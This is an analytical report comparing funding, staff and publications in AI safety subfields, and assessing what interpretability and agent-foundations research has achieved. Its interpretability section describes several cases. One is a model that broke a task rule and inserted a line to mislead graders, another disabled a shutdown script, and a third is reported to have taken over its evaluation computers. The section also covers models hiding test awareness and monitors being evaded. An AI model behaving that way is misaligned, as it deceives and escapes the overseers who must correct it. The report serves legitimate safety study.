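No one appears to have published a full recount for 2026. The *Methodology* gives a growth rate of about 20 percent a year, which would bring McAleese's 604 technical FTEs to about 725 by September 2026. Actual growth may have been faster, because funding increased and research fellowships expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year. Not all of those people will find full-time work in the field.

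### What the conferences accept

Published papers are one measure of what these researchers produce. A public dataset released in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted by three leading machine learning conferences: ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026, and NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety, then placed each in one of 17 subdomains.

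| Subdomain | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people cannot easily check) | 164 | 7.0% |
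| Agent foundations | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Nine others | 214 | 9.2% |

Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 percent. Interpretability has been the largest subdomain since 2023, when it overtook adversarial robustness. Its total of 657 papers happens to equal the number of interpretability preprints in the grants dataset for 2025 alone, so conferences accept only a small part of what interpretability researchers write.

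The classification is more reliable for large subdomains than for small ones. If the language model misclassified one paper in 2,000, it would get about 28 wrong, more than the total for agent foundations or for policy. Even interpretability has an uncertain boundary, because the model had to separate it from explainability research outside AI safety. The dataset's compilers publish the model's reasoning for every paper so that others can check it. They adjusted its instructions to fit their own criteria but did not test its accuracy independently. They did not score how much each paper matters for catastrophic risk, so a narrow technical improvement counts as much as a major result.

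Most of the growth comes from people outside the organisations that McAleese tried to count. The compilers searched the full text of the safety papers for links to known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found them in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but only 150 of the 954 they could retrieve from 2026. They estimate that the search missed about 10 percent of affiliations, far too few to explain the drop in the share of papers with links. This supports the objection that McAleese's count leaves out many academics, and suggests that interpretability has more than 122 FTEs.

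### Why theory and policy papers are scarce

These conferences publish machine learning papers, which usually report experiments on models or mathematical results about how models learn. Interpretability work fits this format well, but agent foundations fits it less well because theorists such as Altair run no experiments and often post their results on specialist forums.

*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* includes blog posts as well as papers. For the year to November 2025, it lists 202 outputs under its interpretability agendas and 65 under its theory agendas, a ratio of about 3 to 1. The ratio of interpretability papers to agent foundations papers at the conferences is 24 to 1. Part of the difference comes from the review's broader category of theory, which includes work on whether an AI system would accept correction. Counting only the 10 theory outputs under "Agent foundations"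 gives a ratio of 20 to 1, close to the conference figure. The review also lists only a selection of outputs, and some appear under more than one agenda. The conferences clearly miss some theoretical work, but how much they miss depends on how broadly agent foundations is defined.

The bias against governance work is easier to see. Counting only conference papers would credit 489 people with just 26 papers over eight years of conferences. Conference proceedings, like preprint counts, leave out briefings and draft standards. Policy journals would be a better source for the academic part of this work, but they still wouldn't record an official's decision to change a bill after reading a memo.

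### Money, people and papers compared

The table below lists the money ranges from the previous section alongside the counts of people and papers. The money covers all years up to November 2026, the staff figures are for 2025, and the papers cover 2019 to 2026, so dividing one column by another would not give a meaningful cost per person or per paper.

| Line of work | Identified money | FTEs in McAleese's lists | FTEs in the Shallow Review | Conference papers |
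|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $1M–$54M | 122 | 384–934 | 657 |
| Agent foundations | $0.2M–$235M | 8 | 14–73 (all theory except the "Agent foundations" entry) | 27 |
| Governance, including pause work | $101M–$387M | 302–489 | not covered | 26 |

By all three measures, a large part of AI safety lies outside these lines of work. Under the strict rule, 86 percent of the money in the ten large grants went to other areas. Of the 604 technical FTEs, 474 were in other areas, as were about 70 percent of the safety papers.

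Headcounts are currently better evidence than funding that agent foundations is neglected. It has by far the fewest people in McAleese's count, and the Shallow Review's figures for theory are also small. The amount of funding is less clear because the high figure depends on counting Resolution's $160 million grant as agent foundations. If Resolution uses that money to hire theorists, future headcounts will be much higher.

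The measures differ most for interpretability and governance. Governance has the most staff in McAleese's lists and the highest range of identified money, but the fewest conference papers. Interpretability has the most papers and little identified money. Company payrolls and the choice of conferences explain much of this. A funder could wrongly conclude from grants alone that almost no one pays for interpretability, or from papers alone that almost no one works on governance.

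A small grant can also expand a small field by a larger proportion. Five new researchers would increase the agent foundations staff in McAleese's list by more than 60 percent, but would increase interpretability staff by only 4 percent and governance staff by about 1 percent.

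## What money spent on interpretability has bought

Spending on interpretability has produced tools that find real faults in AI models before release. There is much less published evidence that a finding has kept a dangerous model off the market. One of the field's largest investments, a method called the sparse autoencoder, has been less useful than researchers hoped. Companies already pay for much of this work, so a donor has to judge both what the tools are worth and which of them would exist without the donation.

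### From a finding to less risk

Suppose a model has a hidden goal. Interpretability reduces the risk only if researchers detect the goal, the developer believes them, and the developer then makes a change that works. The chance that all of this happens is

P(risk reduced) = P(detection) × P(developer convinced, given detection) × P(effective change, given a convinced developer).

If the three chances are 15, 50 and 50 percent, their product is just under 4 percent. The 15 percent is the best rate from the auditing experiment below, and the other two are illustrative guesses. Doubling any of them doubles the product, so a developer's firm promise to act on bad findings could be worth as much as a tool that detects twice as many hidden goals.

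A fair estimate of the return also subtracts what cheaper methods would have achieved. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it costs very little. If that reasoning reveals the same goal, the interpretability tool has only confirmed it.

### Finding a planted goal

The best evidence on detection comes from an auditing game that Anthropic introduced in 2025. Researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective, and auditors then try to identify it. Because the researchers know the answer, they can score the auditors, which they could not do with a goal that arose by accident.

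Anthropic's target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that did whatever it expected to score highly with a reward model, an automated judge that rates answers during training. To plant this objective, the researchers trained Haiku on invented documents about a non-existent Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models. These included giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that told users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. To win, auditors have to show that Haiku is exploiting known errors in the judge, not just list its odd behaviours.

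Interpretability tools helped auditors win the early versions of this game, but Anthropic later explained that the tools worked by leading auditors back to the planted documents. Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the game, has acknowledged that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning, also worked well. Because search is cheap, this lowers the return on the interpretability tools. A real hidden goal also might not have any incriminating documents behind it to find.

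*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the game in which the auditor could not search the training data. The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the target and read explanations from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that turns activations into English. The researchers trained the NLA only on generic text. In a typical win, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the NLA's explanation linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. Auditors won 12 to 15 percent of the time with NLAs and less than 3 percent without them.

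An auditor can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 percent, at the lower success rate, about 80 percent at the higher one, and 26 percent at a rate of 3 percent per attempt. Repeated attempts by the same agent probably fail for similar reasons, which would make the true figures lower. Someone would also have to pick out the one or two correct reports from eight or nine wrong ones.

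The experiment's design probably helped the NLA. The researchers placed it at a layer of the network where earlier work had found signs of the planted objective. When they placed it at a later layer, its explanations mentioned individual biases but not the reward model. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to count evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had given such reports too little credit. The NLA did not help agents find significantly more of the odd behaviours. When agents could search only the data from the first stage of training, which included the fake study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data, but those agents appear to have searched mainly the data from later stages.

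### Noticing that a model suspects a test

A safety test is of little use if the model recognises it and behaves well only because it is being tested. Developers usually learn of this when the model writes that it suspects a test, so they miss the cases in which it suspects one but doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for those cases by running the NLA at 50 sampled points in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses. They counted a response as "aware" if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test.

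Anthropic reports that, by this measure, the model showed awareness of being tested in 16 percent of responses on a test of destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 26 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1 percent in ordinary conversations on Claude's website. It exceeded 5 percent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

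Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether their measure changed as expected. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, and the measured rate of test awareness fell or stayed the same on all of them, though some of the differences were too small to mean much. They also pushed the model's activations toward or away from the idea of being tested, and the rate rose or fell accordingly. The percentages mean little on their own, because sampling 100 points would give higher ones. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the NLA found less awareness than the model's own writing revealed. The measure is good enough for a developer to identify which tests need redesigning, but not to certify that a model was unaware of a test.

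### The global workspace paper

Anthropic published a different way to read activations in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation would affect what the model produces later. For each layer of the network, the researchers compute

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer),

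where h(layer) is the activation at that layer and h(final) is the activation at the last layer, at the same point in the text or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The words with the highest scores are those that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates a general readiness to mention a concept from the use that one prompt makes of it.

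The paper's title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. When the researchers suppressed the representations that the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex reasoning.

The most useful results for safety concern concealed behaviour. During alignment tests, the lens sometimes picked up words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the representations of those words could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to please reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one trained to write malicious code.

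The researchers also used the finding to design a training method. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. Removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. This is evidence for the last step in the chain, because knowledge of a model's internals led to a change that improved its behaviour, although only in a research setting.

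The lens mostly detects concepts that correspond to a single entry in the model's vocabulary, and its output is noisy in roughly the first third of the network. Finding nothing suspicious therefore doesn't show that a model is safe. Outside checking has also been limited. Anthropic's *External commentary* on the paper includes comments from the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, and *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. Neither tests whether the lens would find a goal that nobody had planted.

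### What developers did with the findings

The clearest case of interpretability tracing a problem to its cause involves a minor fault. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, NLA explanations mentioned that language long before the model used it, as if the model had inferred that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

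Another case is closer to the dangers that worry interpretability researchers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros (small automated routines). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. The NLA explanations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model never mentioned this in its written output. Anthropic included the example in the model's system card, the safety document it publishes with a release.

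Interpretability evidence now reaches the people who assess new models. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe no case study in which Anthropic delayed, restricted or cancelled a release because of what an NLA showed. A developer may have made such a decision privately, but without a public example, a funder has to guess the last two probabilities in the formula.

Developers may also be hard to convince. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 work, for example, a sceptic could argue that the model misbehaved because of a side effect of the intervention, not because it had stopped suspecting a test. Nanda and colleagues raise this possibility and say researchers should check for it, though they don't think it happened here. Confirming NLA findings by other methods, as Anthropic tries to do, makes them more convincing but adds to their cost.

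Some of the return comes from the researchers' skills rather than their tools. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even when users asked it not to. The team began by reading the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so the researchers never needed to examine its internals.

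### The disappointment over sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites a model's activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would match one concept people could understand.

The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and then tested whether they helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in 2025. Users had disguised some of the requests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The team trained its detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 others with unfamiliar jailbreaks and different sources. It compared the SAEs with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns directly from the activations.

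The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A detector based on a single SAE entry could not fit the training examples. One based on about 20 entries could, but did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of this gap. The team made SAEs a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. The probe's success was useful in its own right, because it offers a cheap way to monitor models for unsafe behaviour.

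Other tests had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods worked about as well as SAEs for spotting poor-quality data and misleading patterns in it, tasks for which SAEs had seemed promising. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data with known features. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, while still accounting for about 71 percent of the variation in the data.

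That last result matters beyond SAEs, because researchers had often judged progress by how well an SAE could rebuild the original activations. NLAs are also trained to rebuild activations, and they account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation. A funder can learn little from that figure about whether the explanations are true, and the auditing game is much better evidence.

In reply to the DeepMind results, Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat an ordinary probe at this task, so the test provided little evidence about whether SAEs break activations down correctly. Peng, Movva and colleagues accept in their position paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that SAEs may be less effective for acting on known concepts, but consider them especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. The DeepMind team found some support for this when SAEs helped it notice formatting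 differences that would have misled its detectors.

However, Marks also concluded that when an ordinary method solves a problem, interpretability as a whole is less necessary than people thought, which is worse for the field than for SAEs. He doesn't count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier. That definition excludes one of the most practical products of work on model internals, so a funder who counts such probes will calculate a higher return on interpretability than one who doesn't.

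The negative results were also useful because they led researchers to put their effort elsewhere. Subhash Kantamneni, first author on the 2025 paper, later became a lead author on the NLA paper.

### The argument over the pragmatic turn

After its year on SAEs, Nanda's team at DeepMind decided that researchers who follow its pragmatic approach should measure their progress on concrete tasks, such as extracting a planted goal. This advice depends partly on timelines, because the team wants work to be useful within about ten years and particularly values results within two to five.

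One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that for the most important breakthroughs it is nearly impossible to identify a theory of change in advance. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would make possible. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but argues that too many already do because they find that work the most appealing. It admits, however, that it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

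*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) makes a different objection to the turn to pragmatic interpretability. It argues that interpretability projects judged on practical tasks must compete with black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs and avoid interpretability's high overheads. The projects that survive will be those that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model. The essay argues that NLAs fail on both counts, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation and the explanation may be false.

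The point about tracing is correct, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge it. But NLAs raised the success rate in the auditing game at least fourfold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they fail as practical tools. Donors who care about the next few years have good reason to prefer the pragmatic work, while those who expect powerful AI to arrive late, or to look very different from current models, have more reason to fund basic science.

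### Can interpretability reliably catch deception?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that interpretability is urgent because it is a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. On this view, a deceptive AI system could tell testers whatever they wanted to hear, but faking its internal computations looks much harder. If so, companies need tools that can read those computations before they build systems that could cheat on every other test.

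Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already disputed most of this case in 2023, in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He thought that if a company found deception in a model, it would probably do so by ordinary prompting. He was especially critical of enumerative safety, the plan to list every feature in a model and check for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a weapon or to a system that recognises weapons, so the danger lies in how the parts combine and in what the model does in the world. He also quoted the researcher Evan Hubinger's point that a model may not be planning to seize power even if it would do so given the chance, just as a factory robot has no plan for finding itself in a jungle. In that case, an interpretability tool would have no plot to find.

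Later results have weakened part of this critique. Segerie wrote that, as far as he knew, interpretability had taught researchers nothing about deception, but the Mythos Preview case is now a counterexample. Not everyone in the field relies on enumerative safety, either. Marks argues that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. But Hubinger's point still holds, because the planted goal in the auditing game was influencing the model's answers while the auditors watched, and a goal that is dormant during testing would be much harder to find.

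Neel Nanda once shared the more ambitious hope. Wiblin reports that Nanda told 80,000 Hours the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead, and that he sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. One reason for doubt is that current tools miss things, and researchers have no known correct answers to measure how much. Failing to find deception also doesn't prove there is none, and a capable system might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

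Defenders of interpretability usually reply that an unreliable tool can still be valuable as one safeguard among several. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and a monitor of its activations might each miss 20 percent of dangerous actions. Together they would miss only 4 percent if their errors were independent, but still 20 percent if they always missed the same actions. Interpretability's contribution therefore depends less on its accuracy than on whether it catches dangerous actions that cheaper methods miss, and few published comparisons measure this.

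Marks gives another reason to keep investing. Developers may want to know whether a model is reporting what it believes or what it expects the user to believe, but may lack examples that distinguish the two. Ordinary training methods need such examples, but a tool that reads the model's internals might not. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this situation would arise often, since a company could put the same effort into creating the examples. The disagreement matters to funders because Marks expects most of interpretability's value to come from cases like this, and only about 35 percent from discovering problems nobody had anticipated.

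### Side effects on capabilities

Knowledge of how models work could help companies build more powerful ones. Segerie gives the extreme example of researchers turning a model like GPT-4 into readable computer code. People could then improve the code, and an automated system might be able to improve itself.

The evidence so far suggests a smaller effect. Tracing the language fault makes Claude a better product as well as easier to understand, and developers could use the training method from the workspace paper to instil aims other than ethical ones. But tools that perform worse than a simple classifier are unlikely to speed up AI development much, and companies have strong reasons to look for faults in their products without a donor's help. Better tools would increase both the risk and the benefit to safety.

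Using an interpretability tool in training might hide a problem instead of fixing it. If a company penalises a model whenever its activations show suspicion of a test, the model may learn to represent that suspicion in a form the tool can't detect. The company would then see fewer signs of suspicion, but only because the tool had become less reliable. Donors can reduce this risk by favouring audits, which only examine a model, and by asking how developers will use the results in training.

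### What the next dollar would add

Companies have commercial reasons to pay for interpretability, which helps them find the causes of strange behaviour, catch models that cheat in training, and build monitors that customers may want. Investors in Goodfire are betting that other businesses will pay for similar tools. Universities also support a steady supply of papers. A donation toward a new general-purpose method may therefore pay for something that would soon have existed anyway.

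The history of NLAs supports this suspicion. Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while he was in Anthropic's fellowship programme. Two other researchers had proposed something similar in 2023, and another independently developed a closely related approach at about the same time as Anthropic. A grant for the basic idea might have made it appear sooner, but it would probably have appeared anyway. Only Anthropic could give the access needed to apply the method to unreleased Claude models.

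Independent auditing is a clearer gap. Most of the evidence above comes from companies studying their own models, which they have an interest in releasing, and outsiders often can't check it. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that one of their small experiments, on whether Opus 4.6 follows hidden rewards, does not appear to work through the service Anthropic offers the public. Money alone can't fill this gap, because outside auditors still need the company to grant them access. A funder could make a grant for audits of closed models conditional on a written access agreement, or pay for work on models whose parameters are public.

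Small grants can pay for work with public interpretability tools. Anthropic has released its NLA training code, and the website Neuronpedia lets anyone try NLAs and the Jacobian lens on open models. The main stage of training an NLA for Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, took 1.5 days on 16 specialised chips, or 576 chip-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, that is about $1,700, not counting salaries, failed attempts and the earlier stage of training. Running an NLA is a bigger obstacle than training it. It produces about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each token it explains, so explaining every token in a 10,000-token conversation would take about five million. Versions that are cheaper to run would help outside auditors, though Anthropic is working on them too.

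Donors could also pay for fair comparisons between interpretability tools and simpler methods. A start-up that sells a tool has little reason to publish a test in which a simpler method does better. DeepMind did publish such a test, but only after its team had spent much of a year on SAEs. An early comparison would cost far less than another year of work on a method that does not help.

The pragmatic turn may create an opening for donors. If company teams concentrate on problems in current models, fewer people will work on understanding neural networks more deeply, and customers and investors have little reason to pay for that work. A donor who funds it would need to believe that such an understanding is possible and would arrive in time to matter.

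## What money spent on agent foundations has bought

Spending on agent foundations has produced definitions and theorems that other theorists admire, but no developer is publicly known to have used them to make a model safer. Resolution, an alignment organisation that launched in 2026 and itself favours theory, acknowledges that no non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how companies build their largest models. The case for funding this work depends on how it might help with systems that don't exist yet.

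### The case for theory

Researchers can only test existing systems, but the systems that worry them most are much stronger. Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2015 agenda, expects an AI system's abilities to carry over to new kinds of problem much better than its good behaviour does. If he is right, methods that made weaker systems behave well could stop working just when a system becomes dangerous. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is good at recognising safety tests, is a mild example of this.

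*Safeguarded AI clarification questions*, from ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, makes a similar argument about certification. The agency expects testing to be too unreliable because a powerful system might exploit situations that no tester has imagined, and it wants mathematical proof to play a larger part. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the Fields Medal in mathematics in July 2026, is blunter about current practice. He thinks developers ask a model to be good, check whether it is, and do little more if it behaves for long enough, according to Qubit's *Elnyerte a matematika Nobel-díját, aztán bejelentette, hogy az OpenAI-hoz igazol* (2026).

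Altair's argument that a failure may allow no second try also favours theory, though the evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation and attacked the company Hugging Face. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes the incident as almost identical in its course to an attempted AI takeover, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim for full control. People survived the incident and studied it, so some serious failures do allow a second try, but the lessons come from agents that people could still stop.

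Theory can also cover agents that nobody has built and so nobody can experiment on. A theorem about every agent of a certain kind applies to them if they meet its assumptions. That condition is demanding, because theorists have to guess which assumptions future systems will meet. Experimenters can also make predictions about future systems, though less rigorously. For example, if a safety method has worked less well on each of the last four generations of a model, it will probably work less well on the fifth.

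Companies have little commercial reason to fill this gap. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that conceptual work outside the laboratories would matter most if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale, and that laboratories have no particular advantage in many kinds of research. A donation to theory is therefore less likely than one to interpretability to fund work a company would have done anyway.

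### Logical induction

Even critics of agent foundations would have trouble finding a stronger result in the field than logical induction. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), a later paper on related problems, calls it the "crown jewel" of research on logical uncertainty.

The problem is that ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about mathematics. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Probability theory requires that

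if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

If a mathematical statement φ is true, every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect reasoner must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation. No real reasoner can do this, so in *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) looked for a standard that a reasoner with limited time could meet.

Their answer treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 50 percent means anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents. A slow process gradually settles the bets by proving theorems. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss. The rule covers every trader whose strategy a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the computing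 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

Suppose the reasoner gives each distant digit of π a 50 percent chance of being a 7. A trader could sell one share at a time for 50 cents and wait for someone to calculate the digit. If about one digit in ten is a 7, the trader pays out 10 cents per share on average and keeps 40 cents. The trader's profits would grow without limit, so the reasoner breaks the rule unless its price moves toward 10 cents.

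Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard. The algorithm pools the strategies of more and more traders and sets each day's prices so that the pool can gain almost nothing. They also show that the single rule about traders has many useful consequences. In the limit, a logical inductor's beliefs are consistent. It learns patterns before it can prove them, for example that a program's outputs always fall within a certain range. It also learns to describe its own current beliefs accurately, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference, and to give its future beliefs more weight than its present ones. This last property partly answers MIRI's problem of Vingean reflection.

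Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power and has no way to direct that power to particular questions. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. A system could therefore give absurd answers for a million days and still meet the standard, so an engineer could never show from a record of its answers that it fails.

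The theorems do not cover neural networks either. A language model assigns probabilities to the next word, not to every sentence of a formal language, and the paper gives no reason to think that training produces a reasoner that traders can't exploit. Even a model that met the standard might be unsafe, because logical induction concerns beliefs and leaves open what a system wants and whether it tells the truth. The funding produced a much better account of one part of reasoning but no way to check an AI model.

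### Why MIRI left research

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on agent foundations from 2013, then on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. By the end of 2020, Soares judged that that programme had "largely failed".

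In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It thought the alignment field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Most of its researchers had been polled in late 2023, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) connects the two reasons, explaining that MIRI had become more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for long enough that the world could find a realistic way forward.

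This decision is weaker evidence against agent foundations than it may appear. When Soares said a programme had largely failed, he meant the engineering one, not agent foundations. MIRI was also pessimistic about nearly all technical alignment work, most of which it thought avoided the central difficulties. A funder who stops paying theorists because of MIRI's exit should therefore, for consistency, become more doubtful about interpretability too. MIRI's main complaint was lack of time, so by its own reasoning a long halt to AI development would make theory more valuable.

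The decision is still evidence against a high return. MIRI had every reason to think well of its own work and had focused on the subject for longer than anyone else, yet it wrote that little progress had been made relative to what was needed, "including at MIRI". If its researchers could not see a route from their theorems to a safe system within about a decade, a funder who expects powerful AI sooner needs a specific reason to think that others will.

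Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the change. In a note to the announcement, she argued that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and suggested using its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks for safety standards. The theory would then have been useful sooner, because regulators need definitions long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

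### Who still does the work

The agent foundations team left MIRI in mid-2024. Abram Demski, one of its members, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that the decision, and then job hunting and grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. He had been out of work for over a month and had not yet found funding.

Demski later secured grants and donations for 2025 and 2026 and wrote two papers on when an agent should trust another agent or its own future self. The first treated actions that change the agent's own reasoning as a special class with known effects. The second dropped this assumption and gave every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski regards the second paper as an incremental improvement, which is about what one or two years of funding for a theorist can be expected to produce. He also mentored four people, two of whom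 co-authored the first paper.

Agent foundations researchers mostly work alone or in groups of a few people. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) announced a five-day conference on agent foundations for about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, the third in a series. The planned attendance is more than four times the 8 FTEs in McAleese's list, although some attendees probably work mainly in neighbouring fields.

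New people can enter the field through training programmes. MATS has a theory track for researchers with "deep mathematical maturity", on the view that experiments alone may not solve the hardest problems. The track also covers the theory of interpretability and the welfare of AI systems, so not all of its places can be counted as agent foundations.

### Looking where the light is

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theory, thinks the field is small because of how people and funders choose problems. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he compares most safety researchers to the drunk who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

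Wentworth imagines two new researchers with short grants. Alice studies how to get a model to reveal what it really knows. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to governance. Bob studies a method in which AI systems debate each other. He produces some small results, so he continues and keeps getting funded. Neither Bob nor his funders can easily measure whether his work makes a catastrophe less likely, but they can see that he is producing something. Over many such cases, the field fills with people like Bob, whether or not their problems matter most. Wentworth adds that a company that wants to keep building will tend to adopt whichever expert's theory of safety allows it to continue.

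His remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics PhD, who he says can often see how to start on the hard problems. He would also keep them somewhat apart from the existing field so that they don't drift toward easier work.

A later reviewer of the essay said that much of what Wentworth calls "searching under the streetlight" is sensible, because researchers should prefer problems they can make progress on. The reviewer also said Wentworth was wrong about the technical background of people in MATS. Another reviewer liked the essay's account of why researchers avoid hard problems, but thought people with good judgement could do excellent work by following their curiosity.

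Wentworth's story does identify a real problem for funders. A theorist who has published nothing for two years may be stuck on an important problem or on a hopeless one, and the publication record doesn't show which. Funding only visible output would end support in both cases. But his argument doesn't help a funder choose which of these theorists to support, and it doesn't show that the solution lies in agent foundations.

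### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Wei Dai, who has long written about AI safety, gives a different reason to prefer obscure problems. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), he calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, which makes them unlikely to release a system while the problem looks unsolved. He calls a problem illegible if they can't see or follow it, so they may release a system without noticing that the problem remains.

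Dai concludes that solving a legible problem could be harmful, because it removes an obstacle to release and leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. Work on illegible problems doesn't have this side effect. He most values making illegible problems legible, which he thinks is almost as good as solving them.

Whether this holds depends on whether leaders really would wait. Suppose that releasing a system with a legible problem unsolved adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, and that a delay would reduce the risk from illegible problems by 5 points. Let h be the chance that leaders wait until someone solves the legible problem. Then

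benefit of solving it early = (1 − h) × 10 − h × 5 points.

The numbers are invented, but they show how the disagreement depends on h. If h is 20 percent, solving the legible problem lowers the risk by 7 points. The benefit disappears when h reaches two thirds, and Dai's warning applies above that.

Several commenters doubted that h is high. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's Grok chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler". Others thought leaders already understood the alignment problem and ignored it because caution was expensive. Dai also gives a counterargument he attributes to Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center (ARC). On this view, researchers may have to solve legible problems first, such as aligning current models, to gain the skills for less legible ones.

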